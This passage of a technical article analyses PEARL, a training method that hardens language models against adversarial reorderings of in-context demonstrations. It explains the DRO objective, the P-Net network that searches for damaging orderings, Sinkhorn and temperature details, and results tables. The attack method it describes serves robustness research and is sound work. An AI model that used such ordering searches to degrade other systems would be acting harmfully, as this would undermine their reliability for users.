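For Flan-T5-XXL this comes to about 32%. The score also depends heavily on the task. With ten demonstrations and 20 sampled orderings, Llama-2-7B-chat had a majority-vote accuracy of 93.4% and a partial correct ratio of 8.1% on SST-2, which has two labels. On SST-5, which has five, the figures were 50.1% and 56.6%. The same conversion gives worst-case scores over the sampled orderings of about 86% on SST-2 and 22% on SST-5, even though both tasks use the same kind of text. Neighbouring labels on a five-step scale are easy to confuse, and a small effect from the order of the examples may be enough to move an answer from one to the next.

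Consistency rates are also hard to compare between tasks. With two possible answers, the rate cannot fall below 50%, and a model that chose at random between them for each of eight orderings would average about 64%. On a mathematics problem with unlimited possible answers, a rate of 64% would mean that the model repeatedly reached the same result.

The overconfidence rate cannot exceed 100% minus the accuracy, because no single wrong answer can be more common than all the wrong answers together. Some published figures break this limit. For Qwen-2.5-3B with ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2, *Towards Order Fairness* reports an accuracy of 93.48%, which allows an overconfidence rate of at most 6.52%, but it reports 6.91%. The evaluation may have matched answers to labels differently for the two measures. The discrepancy is small, but several differences between training methods on that dataset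 are also small.

The consistency rate is the only one of these measures that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so an operator can track it on live queries by running each query with the examples in several orders. A low rate is a reliable warning of errors, because when a question has a single correct answer, at most one of several conflicting answers can be right. A high rate is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since the model may give the same wrong answer in every order.

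## Training against the worst order instead of the average

Fine-tuning normally lowers a model's average loss on its training data, and a low average leaves room for very high losses under some orderings. The standard objective is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM). Write $p_i$ for the demonstrations of training prompt i in the order in which they stand, $x_i$ for its query, $y_i$ for the desired output, θ for the model's weights and ℓ for the loss. With N training prompts, ERM seeks

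$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; p_i, x_i, y_i)$$

If each set of demonstrations enters this sum in only one order, nothing in the objective keeps the loss low on its other n! − 1 orderings. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 3-shot prompt that appears in training in three of its six orderings. In their example, which is not based on measurements, the model fits those three orderings well and the other three badly.

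The average loss weights each order by how often it appears in training. Suppose 95% of the training prompts mix their labels and have a loss of 0.5, while the other 5% put all the positive examples first and have a loss of 2. The average loss is 0.575. Halving the loss on the rare prompts would lower the average by 0.05, but so would cutting the loss on the common prompts by about a tenth, which may be much easier.

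*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect with topics instead of orderings. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). When reviews made up 10% of the training text and news the other 90%, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

A simple way to make a model less sensitive to order is to shuffle each prompt's demonstrations every time the model trains on it. Training then minimizes the average loss over prompts and orderings, and no ordering is rarer than the others. But five demonstrations can be ordered in 120 ways, so a single harmful ordering still carries less than 1% of its prompt's weight in that average.

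### Distributionally robust optimization

*Distributionally robust optimization* (DRO) replaces the average over the training data with the average under the worst distribution in a chosen set:

$$\min_\theta \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_{(p,x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; p, x, y)\big]$$

The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the *ambiguity set*, often called the uncertainty set. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the formula as a game in which an adversary picks the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest expected loss and the learner adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Because the objective is the highest expected loss over the set, a low value guarantees a low expected loss under every distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$, but not under distributions outside it.

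A larger set of distributions is not always better. Earlier work often used every distribution within some distance of the training data, which lets the adversary move weight freely from one example to another. Hu and colleagues proved that this has no advantage over ERM when the measure is the classification error rate. The adversary raises the error most by shifting weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones, and the size of the increase depends only on how many errors there are. The classifier with the fewest errors on the original data, which is the one ERM is meant to find, therefore also has the lowest worst-case error.

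Oren and colleagues found a different problem with free reweighting. When applied to single sentences, it trains a language model to give high probability to ungrammatical sentences, because they have the highest loss. So they let the adversary change only the mixture of topics, and measured the loss on each topic relative to how predictable that topic is. This lowered perplexity on the reviews by 5.5 points compared with ordinary training on the same mixture.

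In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) used a method called group DRO, in which the researcher defines the groups in advance. The method suits example order because a researcher can list the possible orderings of a prompt without guessing at hidden categories in the data.

### PEARL's stated objective and its algorithm

PEARL's ambiguity set starts from permutations as rules about places, such as "move the last demonstration to the front". Let $Q_\pi$ be the training data after applying the same rule π to every prompt. The set contains all mixtures of these distributions:

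$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{\pi} q_\pi Q_\pi \;:\; q_\pi \ge 0,\ \sum_\pi q_\pi = 1 \Big\}$$

The loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the losses under its parts, and a weighted average is never larger than its largest term. The adversary can therefore do no better than put all the weight on a single permutation. Sagawa and colleagues use the same step to reduce group DRO to the loss of the worst group. Writing $\ell_i(\pi)$ for the loss on prompt i after applying π, PEARL's stated objective becomes

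$$\min_\theta \max_\pi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi)$$

This is the average loss under the worst *shared* permutation, one rule for the whole dataset.

The training algorithm does something else. P-Net, the network from the neural search attack, proposes a separate ordering for each prompt. The language model then trains on the result. If P-Net always found the worst ordering, and leaving aside a regularization term in its own objective, the algorithm would minimize

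$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_\pi \ell_i(\pi)$$

The maximum has moved inside the sum. The two formulas would agree if P-Net produced the same mixture of permutations for every prompt.

Two prompts with two orderings are enough to separate them.

| | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Worst for this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompt 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

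The average over all four losses is 1. Either shared permutation also gives 1, and so does any mixture of the two. An adversary who chooses separately for each prompt gets 2. In general

$$\text{average over orderings} \;\le\; \text{worst shared permutation} \;\le\; \text{average of each prompt's worst}$$

The choice of objective affects which model training favors. The model in the table has a loss of 1 under both shuffled training and PEARL's stated objective, so both favor it over a model whose loss is 1.2 on both prompts in both orders. Training against each prompt's own worst ordering favors the second model, because its loss is still 1.2 while the loss of the model in the table rises to 2.

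If the demonstrations in the training prompts are already in random order, the stated objective is almost the same as the plain average. Applying a fixed permutation to a randomly ordered list gives another randomly ordered list, so every permutation has the same expected loss, and their measured losses differ only by chance. PEARL's training set has 1,950 prompts, and with five demonstrations each prompt has 120 orderings. If the losses of a prompt's orderings are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the worst of the 120 is about 2.6s above the average. Averaging over 1,950 prompts divides the standard deviation by 44, so the worst single permutation applied to all the prompts is only about 0.06s above the average.

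Memorization complicates this a little, because a model that has memorized its training orders will have lower loss on them. But the unseen permutations remain about equally bad, and shuffling deals with them. The worst shared permutation would matter more if the training prompts were ordered systematically, for example if a retrieval program always placed the most relevant demonstration last. Moving the last demonstration to the front would then put the most relevant one first in every prompt, and a model could be consistently bad at handling that order.

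So whatever PEARL adds to shuffling on randomly ordered prompts has to come from choosing the order prompt by prompt. That is also the better target, because it matches the per-query attack and the worst-case score. The flaw lies in the written ambiguity set, which is too small, and a larger one repairs it:

$$\mathcal{Q}' = \Big\{ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_\pi q_{i,\pi}\,\delta_{(\pi p_i,\,x_i,\,y_i)} \;:\; q_{i,\pi} \ge 0,\ \sum_\pi q_{i,\pi} = 1 \text{ for each } i \Big\}$$

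Here δ is the distribution that always yields the prompt in its subscript. Each prompt now has its own weights over orderings, and the stated set is the special case in which all prompts share the same weights. The worst distribution in $\mathcal{Q}'$ gives each prompt its worst ordering, so training on those orderings is still DRO.

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) proves a parallel result for numerical data. If the ambiguity set lets every data point move by at most a fixed distance, the worst expected loss equals the average of each point's own worst loss. That average is the usual objective of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to make it fail.

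The distinction matters most for the performance guarantee that Chen and colleagues derive from their set. As written, it covers an attacker who reorders all prompts by one rule or by a random mixture of rules, but not one who picks a separate order for each query. The guarantee from $\mathcal{Q}'$ covers that second attacker on the training prompts, provided that P-Net finds the worst orderings. Neither guarantee automatically extends to new tasks.

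### When the worst order teaches more than a random one

A model that makes the best possible prediction for every ordering of every prompt minimizes both the average loss and the worst-case loss, even on tasks with several acceptable answers, where the loss can't reach zero. Training against the worst order can therefore give a different result from training on shuffled orders only when the model falls short of those predictions because it has too little capacity, training time or data.

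Theory supports this for training that runs to completion. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) studied every method that trains on a weighted average of the example losses, including most forms of DRO. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, each update adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the parameters. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them fits all the data exactly, so every weighting that reaches zero loss produces the same model. They extended the result to very wide neural networks and showed that it still holds under mild regularization (a penalty on large parameters). A fine-tuned language model is neither linear nor infinitely wide, so the theorem suggests, but does not prove, that the same is true there.

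PEARL's training stops long before this point. The 1,950 prompts have 234,000 possible orderings in total, and in two passes over the data the language model trains on about 3,900 of them, or less than 2%. Which orderings it trains on could well matter, and Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for PEARL's results. A Llama model's training loss levels off within the first pass, and they suggest that after this the model may learn more from hard orderings than from random ones.

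Sagawa and colleagues found the same dependence on stopping early, using three datasets with misleading cues. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blond men are rare. In MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. With standard settings and training to convergence, ERM and group DRO both fitted almost every training example. Their test accuracy on the worst group was the same on CelebA, at 41.1%, and nearly the same on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, DRO still did better, with 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM.

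DRO gained a large advantage once strong regularization or early stopping kept the networks from fitting every training example. The next table gives each tuned method's worst-group test accuracy. The middle column shows results for a simpler remedy, sampling every group equally often.

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
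| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling corresponds to shuffling, and it accounts for most of the gain on the two image datasets. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result on four datasets. Cutting every group down to the size of the smallest gave an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8%, against 80.5% for group DRO, and each pass through the data took about a seventh of the time. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where it beat the next best method by 8.4 points. These results are a reason to expect modest gains from training against the worst order instead of shuffling, unless some orders stay hard to learn even when they appear as often as the rest.

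These experiments reweight groups of different examples, whereas an ordering adversary transforms each example. The closest comparison comes from image recognition, where Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, trained classifiers on slightly rotated and shifted images. They trained one version on a random transformation of each image, and another on whichever of ten random transformations had the highest loss. They then tested both against a grid search over transformations of each image.

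| Dataset | Training transformation | Accuracy, random transformation | Accuracy, worst transformation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Random | 99.35% | 95.79% |
| MNIST | Worst of ten | 99.37% | 97.32% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Random | 90.92% | 58.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 92.35% | 69.17% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Random | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 73.19% | 52.76% |

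The advantage in the last column grows from 1.5 points on MNIST to 10 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet. That fits the argument about zero loss, because training on random transformations nearly solves MNIST and leaves little for worst-of-ten training to improve. Worst-of-ten training also raised average accuracy under random transformations. It took about six times as long as random training, and the comparison does not show how well random training would have done with the extra time.

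Worst-order training also needs a strong adversary, because one that finds only moderately bad orderings would make the training more like ordinary shuffling. Engstrom and colleagues tried to find bad transformations by following the gradient of the loss, but this search often got stuck. On a standard ImageNet classifier it lowered accuracy only to 63%, while the grid search lowered it to 31%. P-Net learns from gradients too, but its attacks on Llama-3 were nearly as effective as exhaustive search, so it seems to mostly avoid this problem.

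### Outliers and orders that are hard for everyone

DRO has performed poorly on messy data because an adversary that can reweight examples puts the most weight on mislabelled or atypical ones. *Contextures* (2025) reports that on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, two DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. After 1,000 suspected outliers were removed, both methods became stable and did better than ERM.

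An adversary that only chooses the order of examples can rearrange a mislabelled prompt but cannot give it more than its 1/N share of the objective, so mislabelled prompts distort training much less than they would if the adversary could also reweight prompts. Training against the worst order also doesn't need the correction for difficulty that Oren and colleagues made for topics, because if order carries no information, the best achievable loss is the same for every ordering of a prompt.

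Recent methods for language models are designed without this protection. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) finds a damaging change to each training input, then adds a DRO step that gives the most damaged examples more weight. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts problems into bins by difficulty and shifts training towards the bins where the model does worst. Either step could be added to PEARL, which weights all prompts equally once it has ordered their examples, but mislabelled prompts would then do more harm.

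A per-prompt adversary can still choose the same kind of change nearly every time. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (2020) reports an image experiment in which some contrast changes made pictures much harder to recognize than others did. Worst-case training mostly used those harder changes, and the model became less consistent across transformations than expected. Something similar could happen with demonstrations if a model with a causal mask nearly always does worst when, say, the most useful example is in one particular position. The model would then train mainly on orders that put the example there.

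A natural alternative to PEARL would be to sample several orderings and train on the worst, as Engstrom and colleagues did with images. This would need no second network. Chen and colleagues compare PEARL with shuffling and with a method that averages the loss over several versions of each prompt. They present the latter comparison as the contrast between minimizing a maximum and minimizing a mean. But those versions contain different demonstrations, not just different orderings of the same ones, so shuffling is the cleaner comparison.

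## PEARL's ordering network, step by step

P-Net has to learn from the language model's loss which orderings make the model perform worse. Gradient-based training makes small changes to numbers, but there is no intermediate step between the orderings AB and BA. PEARL therefore has P-Net produce a matrix of numbers between 0 and 1 that approximates an ordering and can change by small amounts.

Take a training prompt with two film reviews, A (negative) and B (positive), followed by a query.

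### Scoring the demonstrations

Chen and colleagues build P-Net on the encoder of FLAN-large, a Google model much smaller than Llama-3-8B. The encoder turns text into vectors and has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. Its input is the whole training example, which consists of A, B, the query and its correct answer. A marker token precedes each demonstration and the query, and the encoder's output vector for each marker serves as a summary of the text after it.

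The vectors for the n demonstrations form the rows of a matrix H. P-Net then scores every pair of demonstrations:

$$R = g(HWH^\top)$$

W is a matrix of trained weights, and g is a nonlinear function that Chen and colleagues do not specify. Since the size of W depends only on the length of the vectors, the same network can score two demonstrations or six. The query and its answer affect the scores only through attention inside the encoder, because the query's vector is not a row of H.

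Chen and colleagues define $R_{ij}$ as the likely increase in difficulty if demonstrations i and j swapped places. Training doesn't enforce that meaning, and the later steps instead use $R_{ij}$ as a score for putting demonstration j in place i. The two meanings differ when, for example, ABC is reordered to BCA, because all three demonstrations move but no two swap places.

P-Net also represents each place i only by the vector of the demonstration currently there. *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* (Mena, Belanger and colleagues, 2018) trains networks to sort numbers and solve jigsaw puzzles. Those networks give each item a score for each of N fixed places, so the solution doesn't depend on how the items were scrambled. P-Net's proposed order, by contrast, can depend on the order in which the demonstrations arrive. It can follow a rule such as "put the longest demonstration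 first" only if the encoder's vectors also encode each demonstration's position. This is possible because the FLAN encoder uses token positions, but P-Net has to learn it.

### The Sinkhorn operator

A *permutation matrix* has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. A 1 in row i and column j puts demonstration j in place i. The scores in R can be any real numbers, so P-Net passes them through the *Sinkhorn operator*, which Mena and colleagues describe as a version of the softmax function for permutations. (Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one.) The operator takes the exponential of every entry and then normalizes rows and columns in turn:

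$$S^0(R) = \exp(R), \qquad S^{l}(R) = \mathcal{T}_c\big(\mathcal{T}_r(S^{l-1}(R))\big)$$

$\mathcal{T}_r$ divides each row by its sum, and $\mathcal{T}_c$ divides each column by its sum. Normalizing the columns slightly changes the row sums, so the operator repeats both steps. The matrix converges to a *doubly stochastic* one, in which every row and column sums to one.

Suppose P-Net gives A a score of ln 4 (about 1.39) for first place and scores everything else 0. Then

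$$\exp(R) = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two rounds of normalization bring the matrix close to its limit.

| Step | A in first place | B in first place | A in second place | B in second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rows, round 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Columns, round 1 | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.385 | 0.714 |
| Rows, round 2 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
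| Columns, round 2 | 0.661 | 0.328 | 0.339 | 0.672 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The limit can also be found without iterating. Multiplying a row or column by a constant doesn't change the ratio of the diagonal product to the off-diagonal product, so the ratio stays at its initial value of (4 × 1)/(1 × 1) = 4. A doubly stochastic matrix with two rows has p on the diagonal and 1 − p off it, so p²/(1 − p)² = 4, which gives p/(1 − p) = 2 and p = 2/3.

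The normalization has shifted B's place in the ordering too, although P-Net gave B the same score for both places. It ensures that if A is likely to come first, B is likely to come second.

Chen and colleagues call the calculation an optimal transport problem, which means finding how to move quantities from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the sources are the demonstrations, the destinations are the places in the order, and each place holds exactly one demonstration.

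### What the matrix leaves open

The doubly stochastic matrix gives the probability of each demonstration being in each position. Chen and colleagues also describe it as a probability distribution over permutations, but such a distribution generally contains more information. With two demonstrations the two are equivalent, so the matrix above can only mean AB with probability 2/3 and BA with probability 1/3.

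Different distributions over orderings can produce the same matrix. With three demonstrations, choosing at random among ABC, BCA and CAB puts each demonstration in each place with probability 1/3, so every entry of the matrix is 1/3. Choosing at random among ACB, BAC and CBA gives the same matrix. But B comes directly after A in two of the first three orderings and in none of the second three, so a language model that does badly when B follows A would do much worse on the first distribution. The matrix quickly leaves more of the distribution undetermined as demonstrations are added. For five demonstrations, a doubly stochastic matrix has 16 free numbers, while a distribution over the 120 orderings has 119.

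Despite this limit, P-Net can still single out one bad ordering, because the encoder computes new scores for every prompt and any ordering has a set of scores that favours it. However, P-Net can't assign chosen probabilities to several arbitrary orderings of the same prompt.

### Gumbel noise and temperature

PEARL needs a definite ordering to train on, and preferably different ones on different passes. P-Net adds random noise to the scores and divides by a small number τ, called the *temperature*, before applying the Sinkhorn operator:

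$$\Pi = S\big((R + G)/\tau\big), \qquad G_{ij} = -\log(-\log U_{ij})$$

Each $U_{ij}$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and values of $G_{ij}$ produced in this way follow the Gumbel distribution. Mena and colleagues proved what the temperature does. For a score matrix X,

$$S(X/\tau) = \arg\max_{P} \; \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} X_{ij} + \tau\, h(P), \qquad h(P) = -\sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

where P ranges over the doubly stochastic matrices. The quantity h is the *entropy*, which is zero for a permutation matrix and highest when all entries are equal. At a high temperature the operator favours spread-out matrices. As τ falls towards zero, the result tends to the permutation matrix with the highest total score.

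In the example, the order AB has a total score of 1.39 before noise, and BA has a total of 0. With noise added, AB scores higher in about 72% of draws. The Sinkhorn matrix gives 67%, and making each ordering's probability proportional to the exponential of its total score would give 80%. To get exactly 80%, P-Net would have to add one noise value per ordering, which means 120 values for five demonstrations. Adding one per matrix entry takes only 25, and Mena and colleagues acknowledge that this method is a heuristic. The discrepancy should do little harm in PEARL, which requires damaging orderings but not exact probabilities.

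Mena and colleagues warn that if the temperature is too low, the gradients vanish almost everywhere, because tiny changes in the scores no longer change the ordering. If it is too high, the matrix is far from any real ordering. They measured both effects on face photographs cut into 25-piece jigsaw puzzles. Their network misplaced 21% of the pieces with a well-chosen temperature, 36% at 0.01 and 50% at 100.

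PEARL uses a temperature of 0.1. The next table shows how close the orderings are to strict permutations in the two-demonstration example. The last column gives the share of random draws in which each place gets more than 5% of its content from the demonstration that mainly belongs in the other place.

| Temperature | A's share of first place, without noise | Noticeably blended draws, with noise |
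|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 91.0% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 16% |
| 0.03 | 100.0% | 5% |

A temperature of 0.1 makes the matrix look almost perfectly hard when there is no noise, but noise sometimes gives the two orders nearly equal totals, and the matrix then mixes them. These percentages depend on the invented scores, and P-Net could lower them by learning scores that are further apart.

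### Why blended demonstrations need a penalty

The matrix acts on embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the language model's input. If $E_j$ holds the embeddings of demonstration j, the input for place i is

$$\sum_{j} \Pi_{ij} E_j$$

For a permutation matrix this is one demonstration, while for a soft matrix it is a weighted average of several. If every entry is 1/2 in the film example, both places contain the same mixture of the two reviews, with a label halfway between "negative" and "positive". No attacker could type such a prompt, but P-Net could learn to produce it because garbled demonstrations raise the loss. The language model would then train against corrupted content instead of bad orderings.

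Chen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from P-Net's objective. With φ for P-Net's weights and θ for the language model's, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \big( L_{\text{lm}}(\phi; \theta) - \beta L_{\text{ent}}(\phi) \big)$$

$L_{\text{lm}}$ is the language model's average loss on the reordered prompts, $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the matrices Π, and β sets the strength of the entropy penalty. An equal blend of two demonstrations has an entropy of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. At β = 1, such a blend improves P-Net's objective only if it raises the loss by more than 1.39 compared with a definite ordering. For a one-token answer, this means reducing the probability of the right token to less than a quarter of its value under the definite ordering. Blending five demonstrations equally adds a penalty of about 8.05.

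Dong and colleagues had the same problem when they searched for damaging table layouts. They found that temperature alone made the matrices hard enough only at about 0.05 or below, where the calculation became unstable, especially in the low-precision number formats that language models commonly use. So they added an entropy penalty. Their search also ends by converting the blend into a real table. Chen and colleagues describe no such conversion during PEARL's training, and PEARL's temperature is twice the 0.05 threshold, so some of the prompts that the language model trains on are probably still slightly blended.

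With this penalty, the objective as written would push P-Net at least slightly away from proposing all orderings equally often. Chen and colleagues expect that P-Net would ideally end up proposing them equally often, once the language model handles them all equally well. At that point, the loss no longer depends on the ordering, so only the penalty still affects P-Net's weights. P-Net can lower the entropy by moving its scores apart, which makes near-ties rarer but also makes it choose the same ordering more often. In the two-demonstration example, equal scores give noticeable blending in 19% of draws at τ = 0.1, compared with 16% for the scores used above.

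### Demonstrations of different lengths

A weighted average of embeddings requires blocks of the same size. If review A has 12 tokens and review B has 40, their embeddings can't be averaged token by token, and even swapping the reviews without averaging changes where each review starts and ends. Chen and colleagues do not explain how PEARL handles this.

One solution would be to pad every demonstration to the same length with blank tokens and have the model ignore the blanks. The position numbers and the mask that marks which tokens count would then have to move with the demonstrations, but they can't be blended because position numbers are whole and mask entries are either on or off. Dong and colleagues apply the soft matrix to the embeddings and the nearest permutation to the position numbers and mask. If PEARL does something similar, a partly blended prompt has embeddings from two demonstrations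 but the layout of only one.

The difficulty doesn't arise in Chen and colleagues' other experiment, which trains a small transformer from scratch on linear functions. Each demonstration in that experiment is a list of numbers and the function's value for that list, so all demonstrations have the same size.

### Training the two networks in turn

The whole chain from P-Net's weights to the language model's loss consists of smooth operations, so the training program can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect the loss. One cycle runs as follows:

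1. Draw a training example, and have P-Net produce a matrix Π for it.
2. Reorder the demonstrations' embeddings with Π, run the language model, and calculate its loss on the correct answer and the entropy of Π.
3. Adjust P-Net's weights to raise the loss minus the penalty: $\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta_\phi \nabla_\phi (L_{\text{lm}} - \beta L_{\text{ent}})$.
4. After m repetitions of these steps, adjust the language model's weights to lower the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \nabla_\theta L_{\text{lm}}$.

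The learning rates $\eta_\phi$ and $\eta_\theta$ set the size of each adjustment. In step 3, the gradient passes backward through the language model to reach P-Net, but the language model's weights stay fixed. P-Net is trained to raise the same loss that the language model is trained to lower, so P-Net has to keep finding new weaknesses as the language model corrects old ones. As Chen and colleagues write the algorithm, step 4 draws no new example, so the language model trains on the last ordering that P-Net proposed.

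They do not report m. Training lasted 246 steps with 16 prompts each, which is just enough for the language model's two passes over the training data, so P-Net probably made one update for each update of the language model. In that case, PEARL takes little more compute than ordinary fine-tuning, because a single run of the language model can provide the gradients for both networks. Sampling ten orderings and keeping the worst would take ten runs just to choose which one to train on.

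### Settings

PEARL trains both networks with LoRA, and P-Net has about a twentieth as many trainable weights as the language model. Training fits on a single NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Setting | P-Net | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | FLAN-large encoder | Llama-3-8B |
| LoRA rank (size of the added matrices) | 8 | 8 |
| Where LoRA applies | Two attention matrices per layer | All attention and feed-forward matrices |
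| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 or 0.00003 |
| Prompts per step | 16 | 16 |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Sinkhorn rounds | 80 | n/a |
| Temperature τ | 0.1 | n/a |
| Entropy weight β | 1.0 | n/a |

Chen and colleagues give two learning rates for the language model, 3 × 10⁻⁴ in their description of the setup and 3 × 10⁻⁵ in their list of settings. A tenfold difference matters in any fine-tuning run, and it matters more here because it changes whether the language model or P-Net has the higher learning rate. The language model's rate is three times P-Net's at the higher value and less than a third of it at the lower. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to try both.

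The list also gives a value of 0.3 for "noise" without explaining it. If this value multiplies the Gumbel noise, P-Net's choices are much less random than the formula implies. In the two-demonstration example, P-Net would choose the order AB in about 96% of draws instead of 72%.

After training, Chen and colleagues discard P-Net and keep only the language model. The model therefore runs as fast as one fine-tuned in the ordinary way, and its prompts need no special treatment.

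### Sensitivity tests

Chen and colleagues tried entropy weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 and recorded the size of the gradients in both networks. P-Net's gradients were small at 0.3, largest at 1, and smaller again at 3 and 10. They infer that P-Net learns best at 1, and recommend values between 1 and 3. They suggest that at 0.3 P-Net may have satisfied its objective with simple overlaps of meaning between demonstrations, which seems to be the blending that the penalty is meant to stop. The language model's gradients also did not shrink easily at 0.3, possibly because the model kept receiving garbled prompts from which it could learn little.

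Gradient size is an indirect measure, though, because large gradients can come from useful learning or from instability. P-Net's gradient also includes the penalty itself, which grows with β. The test results include neither the entropy of the matrices nor the accuracy of the resulting models, so they only weakly support choosing 1 over 3 or 10.

The paper did test how temperature and the number of Sinkhorn rounds affect final scores, with β fixed at 1. Each cell gives the average score followed by the worst-case score.

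| Sinkhorn rounds | τ = 0.03 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 55.7 / 40.0 | 55.7 / 40.0 | 55.4 / 39.6 |
| 200 | 55.7 / 40.0 | 55.8 / 40.0 | 55.8 / 40.6 |

Chen and colleagues were surprised by how little the scores changed. They do not state which tasks or how many demonstrations they used. The averages are about seven points lower than in their main Llama-3-8B results, so the conditions must have differed.

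Lower temperatures should need more rounds. In the two-demonstration example at τ = 1, each round cuts the remaining error to about a ninth. At τ = 0.1, A's share of second place is still 0.6% after 80 rounds, when it should be 0.1%. That error is too small to matter, which fits the flat results at the two lower temperatures. The only visible gain from extra rounds was one point at τ = 0.3, and it is probably chance, because convergence is fastest there and extra rounds should help least. Mena and colleagues also found that the number of rounds matters little. With a single round, their network misplaced 28% of the pieces in the 25-piece puzzles, only seven points more than in their main results.

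The temperature test also bears on whether leftover blending affects PEARL. In the worked example, lowering the temperature from 0.3 to 0.03 reduces the share of draws with noticeable blending from 46% to 5%. PEARL's scores hardly changed across that range, which suggests that the language model doesn't owe much of its robustness to training on blended prompts. However, the entropy penalty may already have removed most of the blending at every temperature, in which case the test shows only that the penalty works. A direct check would be to train the language model on the nearest permutation of each prompt and use the soft matrix only to calculate P-Net's gradients.

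## How well PEARL works

With four demonstrations in the prompt, PEARL raised the worst-case scores of all five language models that Chen and colleagues tested, by about 6 to 12 points out of 100. Most of the gap between average and worst-case scores remained. PEARL's relative gains look much larger on a synthetic regression task, mainly because the comparison model did worse on that task than a program that always outputs zero.

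### The linear-function test

Chen and colleagues follow the design of *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), which trained small transformers from scratch to do regression from examples in the prompt. Each prompt has its own hidden vector w of d numbers. Each demonstration pairs an input x with the output w·x, and the model must predict the output for a new input. The numbers in w and x come from a standard normal distribution. The score is the squared error divided by d, so lower is better. The worst-case score uses each prompt's highest error across orderings.

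Two simple methods show what the scores mean. The squared output averages d, so a program that always predicts zero scores 1. The minimum-norm least-squares solution does better. With k examples, where k is less than d, it recovers the part of w that lies in the k directions their inputs span, and it sets the rest to zero. The missing part has an average squared length of d − k, so the score is

$$\frac{d-k}{d} = 1 - \frac{k}{d}$$

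No method can do better on average. Both methods also ignore the order of the examples, so their worst-case scores equal their average scores.

Chen and colleagues don't state d. The last column of the table assumes d = 20, which Garg and colleagues used in their main experiments with a model of the same size. PEARL's results are consistent with that value. Its average error with four examples is 0.79, which would be better than the optimum if d were above 19, so d can exceed 19 only by the small amount that sampling error allows.

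| Examples | Baseline, average | Baseline, worst | PEARL, average | PEARL, worst | Always zero | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.45 | 2.67 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 3.34 | 0.79 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The baseline is ERM with a curriculum that starts with few examples per prompt and adds more during training. Its average error is above 1 in every row, which is worse than always predicting zero. Chen and colleagues report that PEARL lowers the average error by 41%, 34% and 32% relative to this baseline. Compared with always predicting zero, the reductions are 14%, 21% and 13%. PEARL nearly matches least squares with three and four examples, but its average error rises with a fifth, even though an extra example should lower it.

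The weak baseline also makes PEARL's worst-case results look better than they are. PEARL cut the worst-case error from the baseline's 5.03 to 1.33, a large improvement, but with four or five examples its error is still higher than that of always predicting zero. PEARL also resisted about twice as many attacks as the baseline at success thresholds above 50%, but that result also looks better because the baseline is weak.

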